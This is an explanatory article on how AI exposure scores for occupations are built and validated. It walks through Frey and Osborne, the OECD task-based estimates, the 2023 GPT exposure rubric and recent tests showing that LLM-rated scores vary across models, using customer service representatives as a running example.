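# Task Exposure to AI and Job Displacement: What the Measures Show

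## What exposure, adoption and displacement mean, and what makes a measure valid

In labour economics, exposure to artificial intelligence is the degree to which AI could do or speed up the tasks that make up an occupation. Researchers usually express it as an exposure score, a single number for each occupation, often calculated by rating each task and averaging the ratings. Governments like these scores because tasks can be rated the week a new model appears, while employment records may take years to show a change. For the same reason, people tend to read the scores as forecasts of displacement, meaning the loss of paid work that would have existed without AI, whether through dismissal or through hiring that never happens. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO), rejects that reading because exposure indicates what the technology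 could do, and employment depends on many other things.

### From a feasible task to a lost job

About 2.8 million people in the United States worked as customer service representatives in 2024. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists thirteen tasks for the job, including giving out information by telephone, keeping records of each contact, working out charges, adjusting bills and passing unresolved grievances to another department. A customer might call to ask why this month's bill is higher than last month's. Five conditions must hold before AI's ability to answer that question leads to a representative losing their job.

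Feasibility means that AI can answer a customer's billing question, or help a representative answer it faster, at acceptable quality. A rater can guess at feasibility from a description of the task. A capability evaluation, which tests an AI system under stated conditions, gives better evidence. A trial with real callers gives even better evidence, because real accounts contain overlapping discounts and half-processed refunds.

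Using AI must also save a firm more than it costs. The costs include the software, connecting it to the billing system, staff to check its answers, and the business lost when customers leave after a wrong answer. The savings come from wages, so a task that AI can do may be worth automating in Ohio but not in a country where call-centre workers earn a fraction of American pay. The ILO brief points out that exposure scores don't include wages. Data on wages, software prices and firms' internal accounts can help show whether automation is worthwhile, but outsiders rarely see the accounts.

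The next step is adoption, the actual use of AI by the firm or its workers. Researchers can measure it with usage logs and surveys. Some include adoption in the exposure score, counting a feasible task only if they see people using AI for it. This measure is called observed exposure.

A firm can adopt AI without displacing its customer service representatives. The software assists a representative when it drafts replies for her to read out, but it replaces some of her labour when it resolves queries before they reach her. A single call centre may use the same product both ways. Distinguishing the two uses requires data from inside the firm, such as the share of contacts that reach a person.

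Last, the total demand for representatives' work must fall. That demand may not fall if cheaper service leads the firm to offer more of it. Payroll and employment records can show whether hours and headcount fell, but not what they would have been without AI.

Small doubts about each step in such a chain add up. Suppose a task is certainly feasible and each of the four later steps has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it. The chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. Representatives can also lose work at a firm that has not adopted AI. Customers may ask their own chatbots instead of calling, or the employer may freeze hiring because it expects AI to do the work next year.

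### Which loss a study counts

Researchers use the word "impact" for several different outcomes at the end of this chain. A hypothetical firm has 1,000 representatives. In an ordinary year, 300 leave and the firm hires 300 to replace them. The firm then installs a system that closes simple queries. Over the following year, 300 people leave as usual, and the firm dismisses another 20, hires only 200, and creates 30 jobs in a new team that supervises the system.

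| Outcome | What it counts | In this firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gross job loss | Jobs that disappear, with nothing deducted for new ones | 120 |
| Net employment change | Jobs created minus jobs lost | −90 for the firm, −120 for the occupation |
| Slower hiring | The fall in new recruits to the occupation | 100 |
| Unemployment | People without work who are looking for it | Not visible in the firm's records |
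| Lower pay | The gap between actual pay and pay without AI | Possible with no job lost |

A count of dismissals would include only 20 of the 120 lost jobs. It would leave out the 100 people the firm would otherwise have hired, and if they found other work, unemployment may not have risen. Displacement, as defined above, is 120, but only if the firm would otherwise have kept its 1,000 representatives.

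Official projections also show that an occupation can keep hiring for years while it shrinks. For 2024 to 2034, O*NET lists a projected decline in the number of customer service representatives but 341,700 job openings, because openings include the replacement of people who leave. The site has since moved to projections for 2025 to 2035, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). The projected decline covers all causes, and the page does not attribute it to AI.

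Whether an effect looks alarming can depend on which outcome a study measures. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research group Cohere Labs, describes a 2025 study by Dominski and Lee that reported several outcomes separately. A ten-point rise in an occupation's exposure was associated with a very large fall in employment, of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points, but with only 0.31 fewer hours (under twenty minutes) in the main job.

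### O*NET and the limits of a task list

Most exposure scores start from the O*NET database, so they share its strengths and gaps. O*NET profiles 923 occupations and links more than 19,000 task statements to some 2,000 broader "detailed work activities". The U.S. Department of Labor compiles it mainly from continuing surveys of workers, but uses occupation experts when workers are hard to find or the occupation is new. O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) defines these experts as people with five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, at least one year in the occupation, and some contact with it in the past six months. The process has recently included language models. In *Adding Drone-Specific Tasks to the O*NET Database*, Lewis, Gregory and Morris (2025) report that they asked ChatGPT to propose tasks involving drones, had analysts and experts check the proposals,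 and updated 55 occupations.

O*NET is not a good record of how work changes over time, even though new releases come out every quarter. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) cites a National Academy of Sciences report and describes O*NET's survey method as slow to update and not designed for research over time. If a task appears in the 2026 list but not in the 2020 one, the work may have changed, or the survey may have been late to record work that people were already doing.

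Researchers commonly calculate an occupation's exposure as a weighted average of the exposure of its tasks. If task *i* has exposure *eᵢ* and O*NET importance *wᵢ*, the occupation's score is Σ*wᵢeᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*. Because the weights measure importance rather than time, a score of 0.5 does not mean that AI could take over half of the working day, although people often read it that way.

The list also omits parts of the job. One of the representatives' thirteen tasks is resolving complaints "by performing activities such as exchanging merchandise, refunding money, or adjusting bills", which covers the refund but not the five minutes spent calming the caller down. O*NET has information on this in other parts of the profile. It reports that 42 per cent of the representatives it surveyed deal with unpleasant or angry people every day, and it lists empathy and self-control under "work styles". A score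 that uses only the task statements misses this information. Tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to explain it, is harder still to list because the survey depends on workers describing what they do. Lund and colleagues quote Eloundou and colleagues, whose 2023 scores are the most widely used, as cautioning that their own analysis would largely fail if tasks do not represent how people really perform most of the work in an occupation.

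### Validity belongs to a claim

Researchers cannot directly observe an occupation's true exposure to AI, so they cannot check an exposure score against it. Psychologists had the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, and the standard answer comes from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A construct is an attribute that researchers postulate but cannot observe directly. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of that construct.

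Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Reporting the correlation needs no defence, but claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The researcher must work out what else should be true if the test measures anxiety, then check it. For example, friends should rate high scorers as tense, and scores should have little to do with career aims. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations around a construct its nomological network. Exposure scores need the same treatment. If vacancies fall in occupations with high scores, a researcher who claims that AI exposure explains the fall must weigh that explanation against interest rates, offshoring and the end of a hiring boom.

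A failed prediction is just as open to interpretation, since "any link in the chain may be wrong". If high-scoring occupations lose no jobs, the score may be a poor measure of exposure, or the theory may be wrong because AI mostly assists workers. The study may also have looked too early or at too few workers. Cronbach and Meehl allowed researchers to revise a theory after a failure, provided that they tested the revised version on new data. By that rule, a forecaster who explains a missed forecast by slow adoption has proposed a new theory and needs new evidence for it.

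Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) argues that validity is a property of what scores mean and the actions people base on them, not of the test itself. Messick also applied this principle to social indicators such as school dropout rates, so extending it to occupations is reasonable. An exposure score can therefore be valid for choosing which occupations to study but invalid for judging whose job will be lost. Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a measure leaves out part of the concept, as when a task list omits handling angry callers. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something outside the concept affects the score, as when raters give higher scores to any job that involves a computer.

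Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed writing out the whole argument from score to conclusion and then testing its assumptions, starting with the most doubtful. The claim that many representatives will lose their jobs because their occupation scores highly assumes first that the raters judged each task correctly, that the listed tasks cover the job, and that the weights combine them sensibly. It then assumes profitability, adoption, substitution and falling demand. Most research on the scores concerns the early assumptions, but the later ones look weaker. Kane saw the same habit in educational testing, where researchers collected whatever evidence was convenient.

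### Four checks on a score

A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when the rater, model or occasion changes. Lund and colleagues report that Yin and colleagues (2026) had three recent language models apply the 2023 rubric, which asks whether an AI tool would at least halve the time a task takes. The models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. AI improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026, so a feasibility score that did not change over those years would be suspect. But that improvement cannot explain disagreement between raters who assess the same AI tool at the same date.

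Convergent validity is agreement between measures of the same concept. The ILO brief compares several scores with wages across occupations. Frey and Osborne's 2017 automation score has a correlation of −0.56 with wages, and a score by Felten and colleagues has a correlation of +0.54. If both figures cover the same occupations, the correlation between the two scores can be at most about 0.40. The scores are poor substitutes for each other, which is less surprising given that Frey and Osborne wrote before generative AI.

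Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement in the Age of AI*, a methods lecture for economists, warn that agreement between measures produced by different AI models can also mislead, because the measures may agree only as a result of errors that come from shared training data and design. They also distinguish applying a definition correctly from having the right definition. When a language model's ratings match human ratings on the same rubric, the match is evidence that the model applied the rubric correctly, but not that the rubric captures exposure.

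Discriminant validity is the degree to which a measure is distinct from other concepts. Customer service representatives can answer calls from home because they work with a screen and a headset, which also makes their work easy to hand to software. If an exposure score largely tracks suitability for remote work, a retreat from home working could cut jobs in high-scoring occupations and look like an effect of AI. Cronbach and Meehl show how to quantify such contamination. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. This calculation is harder to apply to exposure, because screen work is easier to hand to software, so some of the overlap is not contamination.

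Predictive validity is how well a score predicts the later outcome it is used to forecast. According to Lund and colleagues, Frank and colleagues (2025) found that no single exposure score predicted unemployment risk well, while a combination of five explained 29.8 per cent of the variation between occupations. The combination gave more weight to the more informative scores, so this figure may overstate how well it predicts. A stricter test would fix the weights first and then check the predictions against later data. Because the result concerns unemployment, it does not show that the same combination predicts pay or how many representatives a call centre will hire next year.

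## Scores made by judging occupations and tasks

Most exposure scores begin with people judging what a machine can do, and the result depends heavily on whether researchers score whole occupations or individual jobs. In the 2010s, two research teams used the same expert opinions to estimate the share of US jobs at high risk of automation. One team scored occupations and arrived at 47 per cent, while the other scored individual workers' jobs and arrived at 9 per cent.

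### How seventy labels became 47 per cent

The higher figure comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which appeared in a journal in 2017. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to read O*NET's descriptions of 70 occupations and judge whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the tasks in each, given enough data. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought all of its tasks could be automated and 0 otherwise, and they labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, count 37 of the 70 occupations as labelled 1.

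Frey and Osborne then used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled cases how to label new ones, to extend the labels to 702 occupations with 138 million workers. The classifier did not use the task descriptions that the experts had read. It used nine O*NET ratings, which Frey and Osborne chose to represent three "engineering bottlenecks", or kinds of work that they expected to stay hard to automate:

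- perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces)
- creative intelligence (originality, knowledge of fine arts)
- social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others)

On O*NET's manual dexterity scale, the example of a low level is screwing in a light bulb, the medium example is packing oranges quickly, and the high example is open-heart surgery.

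For each occupation, the classifier combines the nine ratings into a single number, *f*, and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an *f* of 2 gives 0.88. The ratings can affect *f* nonlinearly, so originality, for example, could matter only in jobs that need little dexterity. Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Its average score was 0.894, which means that, given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked them in the right order about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The labels therefore follow a pattern in the nine ratings. The test could not show whether the labels were right, because it only compared the classifier's output with other labels from the same experts.

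Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7. Those occupations held 47 per cent of US employment, or about 65 million jobs. This total includes every worker in an occupation at 0.71 but none in an occupation at 0.69. The 47 per cent figure is the share of workers in occupations whose ratings resemble those of the occupations that the experts considered fully automatable. Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs were potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and that they were not forecasting changes in the mix of occupations. But they also wrote that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", which reads as a forecast.

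Several of the labels look doubtful. The experts labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, but Coelli and Borland point out that the job includes interviewing staff and interpreting accounts to give advice. The assumption that enough data existed also left out the work of collecting it, which is a real part of many jobs. Twelve of the thirteen non-routine cognitive occupations that the experts labelled automatable have average or higher O*NET ratings for getting information. Coelli and Borland also object that Frey and Osborne picked their nine ratings from 246 available job characteristics without much justification.

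Frey and Osborne hoped to limit bias by labelling only the clearest cases. *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence*, from the US think tank American Action Forum, argues that this only selects the jobs on which everyone agrees. If machine-learning researchers as a group overrate machine learning, they can agree on a label and still be wrong.

Waiters are an example of how hard it is to settle a disagreement between the experts and the classifier. The experts labelled them not automatable, but the classifier gave them a 94 per cent probability. In a later reply to critics, Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, argued that the classifier had been right, because a restaurant chain without waiters, Eatsa, opened in 2016. One chain shows that a restaurant can open without waiters, but not that everything waiters do can be automated. It is just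 as possible that the experts noticed something about waiting tables that the nine ratings leave out.

### Why the same labels also gave 9 per cent

An occupation-level score treats all bookkeepers as if they did the same work. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) thought this was the main flaw in Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent figure, as they wrote in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation and retail salespeople 92 per cent. Yet in a US survey, only 24 per cent of the clerks and 4 per cent of the salespeople did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

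Arntz and colleagues therefore turned to the Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers describe what they do in their own jobs. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the survey across countries. The researchers matched each American in the survey to Frey–Osborne scores by occupation and used a regression to estimate how the scores varied with the tasks people reported. The survey recorded only broad occupational groups, so each person started with several candidate scores. After each round of the regression, the researchers put more weight on the candidates closest to its prediction, and they repeated this until the weights settled. They then counted the workers whose predicted score was at least 70 per cent.

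The result was 9 per cent both in the United States and on average across 21 OECD countries, ranging from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria. The estimates for the other countries reuse the relation between tasks and risk found among American workers, which assumes that workers who report the same tasks face the same risk in every country.

Looking at tasks explains most, but not all, of the gap between 47 per cent and 9 per cent. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) found that the high-risk share falls from 38 per cent to 9 per cent, other things being equal, when the estimate accounts for how tasks vary within occupations. The drop from 47 to 38 per cent presumably reflects the different survey and its broader occupational groups. *No need for automation angst but automation policies*, published by the German think tank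 Das Progressive Zentrum, attributes the larger drop to specialisation. Workers in the same profession seem to settle into different niches that are hard to automate, and an average description of the profession hides this.

The cut-off at 70 per cent may also account for part of the fall. Suppose that five of ten workers have a score of 0.95 and the other five have 0.05. The average is 0.5, and half of the workers are at high risk. A regression that only partly explains these scores will predict values closer to the average, perhaps 0.65 and 0.35. The average is still 0.5, but nobody is at high risk. Arntz and colleagues found that scores moved from both extremes towards the middle. Some of this movement must be real variation between jobs, but some may only reflect how imperfectly survey answers predict the Frey–Osborne scores, and the headline figure does not separate the two.

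A later OECD study, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training*, used the same survey with finer occupational groups and bottlenecks closer to the original ones. According to Osborne and Frey, it put 14 per cent of jobs above a 70 per cent risk of automation and another 32 per cent between 50 and 70 per cent. Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 50 per cent would have raised the share of jobs counted as high-risk from 14 to 46 per cent.

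Osborne and Frey also objected that the regression behind the 9 per cent included workers' sex, education and income alongside their tasks, so a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi would appear safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven one for decades. This criticism seems fair, because whether a machine can drive the taxi does not depend on the driver's degree, although higher pay may sometimes indicate more complex work that the survey missed. They also doubted that the work of truck drivers or cashiers varies enough to explain such a large gap. Their claim that their own model is more accurate than the OECD's is weaker, because they measured accuracy by how well each model reproduces the original labels.

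Frey and Osborne argued more convincingly that firms simplify work in order to automate it. They had given the example of Kiva Systems, a robotics firm that put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could find their way around. Online shops likewise sell the same goods as a retail salesperson without face-to-face contact, so nobody had to build a machine that could chat with customers. Arntz and colleagues treat that contact as protecting the salesperson from automation.

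The lower estimate also uses the same labels for the 70 occupations, so a mistake in labelling accountants, for example, would affect both figures. Neither figure accounts for cost or for jobs that do not exist yet. Arntz and colleagues said their 9 per cent was not an estimate of job losses either, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates some work.

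### Abilities and patents

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods that researchers have used to avoid asking whether a machine could do a particular job, then presents its own.

Felten, Raj and Seamans linked what AI systems can do to the human abilities that O*NET rates for each occupation, and combined the links into one score per occupation. An occupation scores highly if it relies on abilities in which AI has become strong. A high score does not mean that AI can do the job's tasks, since most tasks need several abilities at once. The index also does not separate the jobs AI would help from those it would replace.

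Webb compared the text of patents with the text of job tasks, so an occupation scores highly if many patents describe what its workers do. He produced separate scores for AI, software and robots, each on a scale from 1 to 100 with the middle occupation at about 50. A score of 80 places an occupation above most others and does not mean that AI could do 80 per cent of the work. Patents are useful because nobody wrote them to answer a question about jobs. But they show what inventors wanted to protect, whether or not the invention worked or sold. A general language model can also do many things that nobody patented individually.

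### The 50 per cent test

Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, created a score specifically for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They had people and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, separately rate tasks and work activities from O*NET.

Raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop, the usual software for the task, and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model could take in about 2,000 words of text and had no information from the past year unless the worker supplied it. They then judged whether access to the model would cut the time for the task by at least half, at the same quality. Quality counted as the same if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that the worker had used AI.

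| Label | Condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | AI would not halve the time, or would lower the quality | Repairing faulty products, demonstrating something in person |
| E1, direct exposure | The language model alone would at least halve the time | Translating a text, summarising a medium-length document, writing code |
| E2, exposure through added software | The model alone would not halve the time, but software built on it could | Searching a company's own documents, suggesting live replies to customer service agents |

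Raters could also label a task E3 if it needed a system that could view or create images, but Eloundou and colleagues counted these tasks as E2 in all their results. Answering a customer's question about a billing error would probably be E2, because the model cannot help much until somebody connects it to the account.

Eloundou and colleagues define exposure as a proxy for economic impact that does not separate helping workers from replacing them, so a task can count as exposed even if AI could not take it over. The worked examples given to raters include an allergist prescribing medication, which is labeled E2 with a note that a human must still make the final decision. Negotiating a contract is also labeled E2, although both sides would have to agree to use the tool.

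"GPTs are GPTs" calls its threshold of a 50 per cent time saving "somewhat arbitrary". The researchers chose it partly because raters could interpret it easily and partly because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. The threshold makes the labels coarse, since a task on which AI saves 45 per cent of the time is grouped with tasks on which it saves none, and a task on which it saves 50 per cent is grouped with those it finishes in seconds.

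The human raters were the paper's authors and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew more about language models than about most of the occupations. They usually rated a work activity without knowing which occupations it belonged to, which caused some odd results. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to online merchants, who do it on a computer, and to casino cashiers, who hand over money in person. The choice of AI rater also affects the scores, as Yin and colleagues showed by comparing three models.

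Three formulas turn the labels into a score for an occupation. If E1 and E2 are the shares of its tasks with each label, then:

- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

In most of the results, tasks that O*NET lists as core to the occupation count twice as much as supplementary ones. Eloundou and colleagues use β as their main score. It gives E2 tasks a weight of 0.5 because they need extra investment in software before AI can speed them up. The weight is a round number, and nobody estimated it from what the software costs or how often firms build it.

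### Ten tasks and three scores

An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0, has a β of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 50 per cent. The table shows this occupation's three scores alongside the share of US workers whose occupations score about half or more in the human ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

| Score | Weight on E2 | The ten-task occupation | US workers in occupations scoring about half or more |
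|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 30% | 3% |
| β | 0.5 | 50% | 19% |
| ζ | 1 | 70% | 49% |

The paper's two famous results both use β. About 80 per cent of US workers are in occupations with at least 10 per cent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent are in occupations with at least 50 per cent exposed. This wording is loose even as a count of tasks, because an occupation with ten tasks reaches a β of 50 per cent if five are E1 or if all ten are E2, and it needs only two E2 tasks to reach 10 per cent. The gap between 3 and 49 per cent comes entirely from the authors' assumptions about software that mostly did not exist when they wrote.

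The three scores do not measure the share of working time saved. If each of the ten tasks takes four hours of a 40-hour week, halving the time spent on the E1 tasks saves six hours, or 15 per cent. Halving the time spent on the E2 tasks as well brings the saving to 14 hours, or 35 per cent. These are minimum savings, since an E1 or E2 label means that the time can be cut by at least half. The tasks may also take unequal amounts of time, which changes the saving but leaves the occupation's β at 50 per cent. If the seven exposed tasks fill only ten hours of the week, halving that time saves five hours, or 12.5 per cent. If they fill 30 hours and AI does nearly all of that work, the saving approaches 75 per cent, which is more than any of the three scores.

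The score is an even weaker guide to the share of jobs lost. Suppose a firm employs ten people in this occupation and saves 35 per cent of their time. If the amount of work stays the same and the firm can divide it up perfectly, it needs the equivalent of 6.5 people. If the lower cost brings in 54 per cent more work, it needs all ten. If the firm never buys the software for the E2 tasks, the saving stays at 15 per cent and the firm may not change its staffing.

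### How the scores reach policy

The 47 per cent figure spread quickly. According to the New Statesman, a British magazine, President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and the Bank of England both adopted the method behind it, and an architect of Finland's basic-income trial cited the study. Researchers also applied the US scores to jobs in other countries. Examples listed by Coelli and Borland include Australia, Singapore, Japan, South Africa and 40 developing countries covered in a World Bank report. Arntz and colleagues cite resulting estimates of 35 per cent for Finland and 59 per cent for Germany. Such estimates assume that a German bookkeeper does the same work as an American one, so the differences between countries come only from how many people work in each occupation.

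The 2023 scores have since taken over much of this role. Lund and colleagues traced studies that reuse them and found that the original cautions are often left out. One of the 2026 studies on their map, by Heck and colleagues, draws on the scores only through two other papers. Even Lund and colleagues first define exposure as the percentage of tasks that a language-model tool "can assist with", which is a much lower standard than the 50 per cent test they mention later.

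Using the scores outside the United States brings further problems. Humlum and Vestergaard used them to choose which occupations to follow in a study of chatbots in Danish firms. They had to translate American occupational codes into international ones, so they could include only occupations with a clean match. Lund and colleagues note that O*NET has no separate category for data workers, the people who label and clean the material used to train AI. Many of them work in poorer countries, and no score built on O*NET can include them.

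The scores are also getting old. Lund and colleagues compare the model behind the 2023 scores with the best models of 2026, using an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, and find a rise of 26 per cent. The index has no natural unit, so this does not mean that 26 per cent more tasks are exposed. The rubric is a clearer sign of age, because chatbots now search the web and read documents far longer than 2,000 words. Some tasks that raters labelled E2 in 2023 would therefore be E1 today, but studies that still use the 2023 β count them at half weight.

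A government deciding whom to help can reach opposite answers depending on which score it uses. Frey and Osborne used dishwashers as an example of workers more at risk than public relations specialists, because washing dishes takes little social intelligence. In Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings, dishwashers have no exposed tasks and public relations specialists have a β of 81 per cent. The two studies covered different technologies, since Frey and Osborne included robots and Eloundou and colleagues did not. But Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks were also a prediction about technology. They thought highly creative occupations were unlikely to be automated within decades, and ten years later writers and authors were near the top of the exposure ranking. Recent measures agree more closely about which jobs are exposed. In *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed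 a range of them and found that they converge in rating higher-paid jobs as more exposed.

The most exposed workers do not necessarily need the most help. Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Manning and colleagues that combined exposure with workers' savings, transferable skills, age and ability to move. In that study, workers in highly exposed occupations tended to be better placed to adapt than others. A retraining fund allocated by exposure alone could miss smaller groups, in certain occupations and regions, who are both exposed and badly placed to find other work.

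All of these uses assume that a job is the sum of its listed tasks, and Eloundou and colleagues said the validity of their own analysis depends on that assumption. They pointed out that a list leaves out tacit skills, that some parts of a task may be easier to automate than others, and that one task may have to wait for another. A customer service representative, for example, can correct a bill only after finding the mistake. Software that halves the time needed to enter the correction would make that task exposed, but if the representative spends most of the call finding the mistake, the customer will hardly notice the difference.

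## Tests of whether exposure scores are reliable and measure AI

Language models now do much of the rating behind exposure scores, so a score can depend on which model a researcher chooses. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, found a 3.6-fold gap between three models' average scores on the 2023 rubric. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, add that the models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, that their averages ran from 0.14 to 0.51, and that they agreed on 57 to 73 per cent of the labels. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two models that each labelled half of the tasks E0, a quarter E1 and a quarter E2 at random would agree on 37.5 per cent of them.

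The disagreement between models also changes estimates of AI's effect on the labour market. Yin and colleagues used each model's scores in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how an outcome changed in more exposed and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. For counties, one model's scores gave a statistically significant negative estimate, while another's gave a positive estimate that was not significant. These two results may conflict less than they seem to, because an insignificant positive estimate is often compatible with a small negative effect. But the choice between these models would have determined whether a researcher reported harm or no clear effect.

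Random errors in a score would usually only pull estimates based on it towards zero. Yin and colleagues argue that the errors in exposure scores are not purely random. For example, if a model overrates clerical tasks and clerical jobs are declining for other reasons, its scores will make AI look more harmful than it is.

Models can agree much more closely with a different rubric. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used models to rate how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives feedback on its attempts. The rating model gave a task 0 if it needed a human body. Otherwise it rated the task from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as how easily someone could check the result. The main model's occupation scores correlated 0.971 and 0.965 with those of two other models. Part of this agreement is easy to achieve, because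 44 per cent of the tasks received a 0 for being physical, and models rarely disagree about whether a task such as sanding a floor is physical. Across individual tasks, the correlations were between 0.868 and 0.898.

### Why the order can hold when the level does not

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in Britain, in *Nine Raters, One Index*. Nine models from three developers rated 44 work activities, such as writing long documents, separately for each of 25 occupational groups. The rubric resembled the 2023 one but required a time saving of only 25 per cent. Henseke and colleagues then calculated a score for each worker in a national survey, giving more weight to activities the worker considered important.

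The models mostly ranked jobs in a similar order of exposure. The rank correlation between two models, which is 1 if their orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. But the share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, depending on the model.

Models can rank jobs in the same order and still differ on how many are highly exposed. Suppose that one model gives a cleaner 0.20, a shop assistant 0.38 and an accountant 0.48, and another gives each of them 0.05 more. The order is the same, but only the second model puts the accountant above 0.5. If many jobs score just below that line, slightly higher scores put a large part of the workforce above it. The nine models' average scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, a much smaller difference than in their shares of highly exposed jobs. When Henseke and colleagues raised the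 required time saving from 25 to 50 per cent, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 per cent, but the old and new rankings still correlated at about 0.9.

A ranking is therefore good enough for choosing which occupations to watch, or for comparing more and less exposed groups over time. It is not enough to establish that a third of jobs are highly exposed. A ranking redone each year also cannot show whether exposure is rising, because the average percentile is always 50. The positions of individual occupations are less certain than the overall order. Media professionals ranked anywhere from 1st to 15th among 78 occupations, depending on the model.

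Henseke and colleagues also measured which changes to the rating process alter the order most. The table gives the reliability of a single rating, where 1 would mean that the change did not alter the order.

| What differed between the ratings | Reliability of one rating |
|---|---|
| Repeat runs of the same model | 0.891 to 0.962 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| Version of the model, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
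| Developer of the model | 0.756 |
| Version of the model, within Google | 0.745 |

Getting stable scores from five runs of one model tests only the smallest of these sources of error. Switching between versions of Google's model changed the ranking about as much as switching to another developer's model.

### What averaging cannot remove

Averaging the ratings of all nine models raised the reliability of the order from 0.75 to 0.96, as the standard formula for averaging raters predicts. If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which is about 0.96 when *r* is 0.75 and *k* is 9. The formula assumes that the raters make independent errors.

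Henseke and colleagues treat each rating as the sum of four parts: true exposure, an error common to all the models, an error specific to the model or its developer, and chance. Averaging across models reduces only the last two. Suppose a task's true exposure is 0.40 and three models rate it 0.56, 0.48 and 0.46, for an average of 0.50. If every model overrates the task by 0.10 on top of its own error, adding more models will keep the average near 0.50. The reliability figure does not reflect this shared error, because it is calculated as if everything the models have in common were true exposure.

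Dell and Rambachan's warning about shared training data applies here, since that data probably includes research and news about which jobs AI will affect. Surveying workers does not fully solve the problem, because a worker who has heard that AI helps with problem-solving may be more likely to describe her own software as AI. Her answer and the model's rating could then reflect the same public discussion. Henseke and colleagues found that their index correlated 0.758 with the human version of the 2023 scores and 0.753 with the GPT-4 version. The similar correlations are some evidence against errors that only language models make, but they are not evidence against errors that people also make.

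### How remote work changes the vacancy result

The choice of model made little difference to Henseke and colleagues' findings on pay. After 2022, hourly pay in an occupation at roughly the 75th percentile of exposure fell by about 2 per cent relative to pay in one at the 25th, and the estimates ranged only from 1.8 to 2.2 per cent across the nine models. But this pay gap was already narrowing before ChatGPT was released, so the agreement between models is not evidence that AI caused the fall.

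After 2022, new job adverts fell by about 13 per cent in the more exposed occupation relative to the less exposed one, and there was a fall whichever model's scores were used. But occupations with high scores also tend to be ones that people can do from home, so the fall may reflect remote work rather than AI. Exposure had a correlation of 0.82 with the share of full-time staff who mainly worked from home in 2021–22.

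Henseke and colleagues therefore added a telework control, which lets adverts for home-based occupations follow their own path over time. In effect, it compares occupations equally suited to home working but with different exposure. The average estimate changed from a fall of 13 per cent to a rise of about 10 per cent, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Seven models gave statistically significant rises, the largest about 18 per cent, and two gave falls of less than 2 per cent.

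A correlation of 0.82 means that telework accounts for 0.82², or 67 per cent, of the variation in exposure between occupations. The estimate then depends on the remaining third, where differences between the models matter much more. Disagreement between models made up 98 per cent of the uncertainty in the final vacancy estimate, compared with about 5 per cent for pay.

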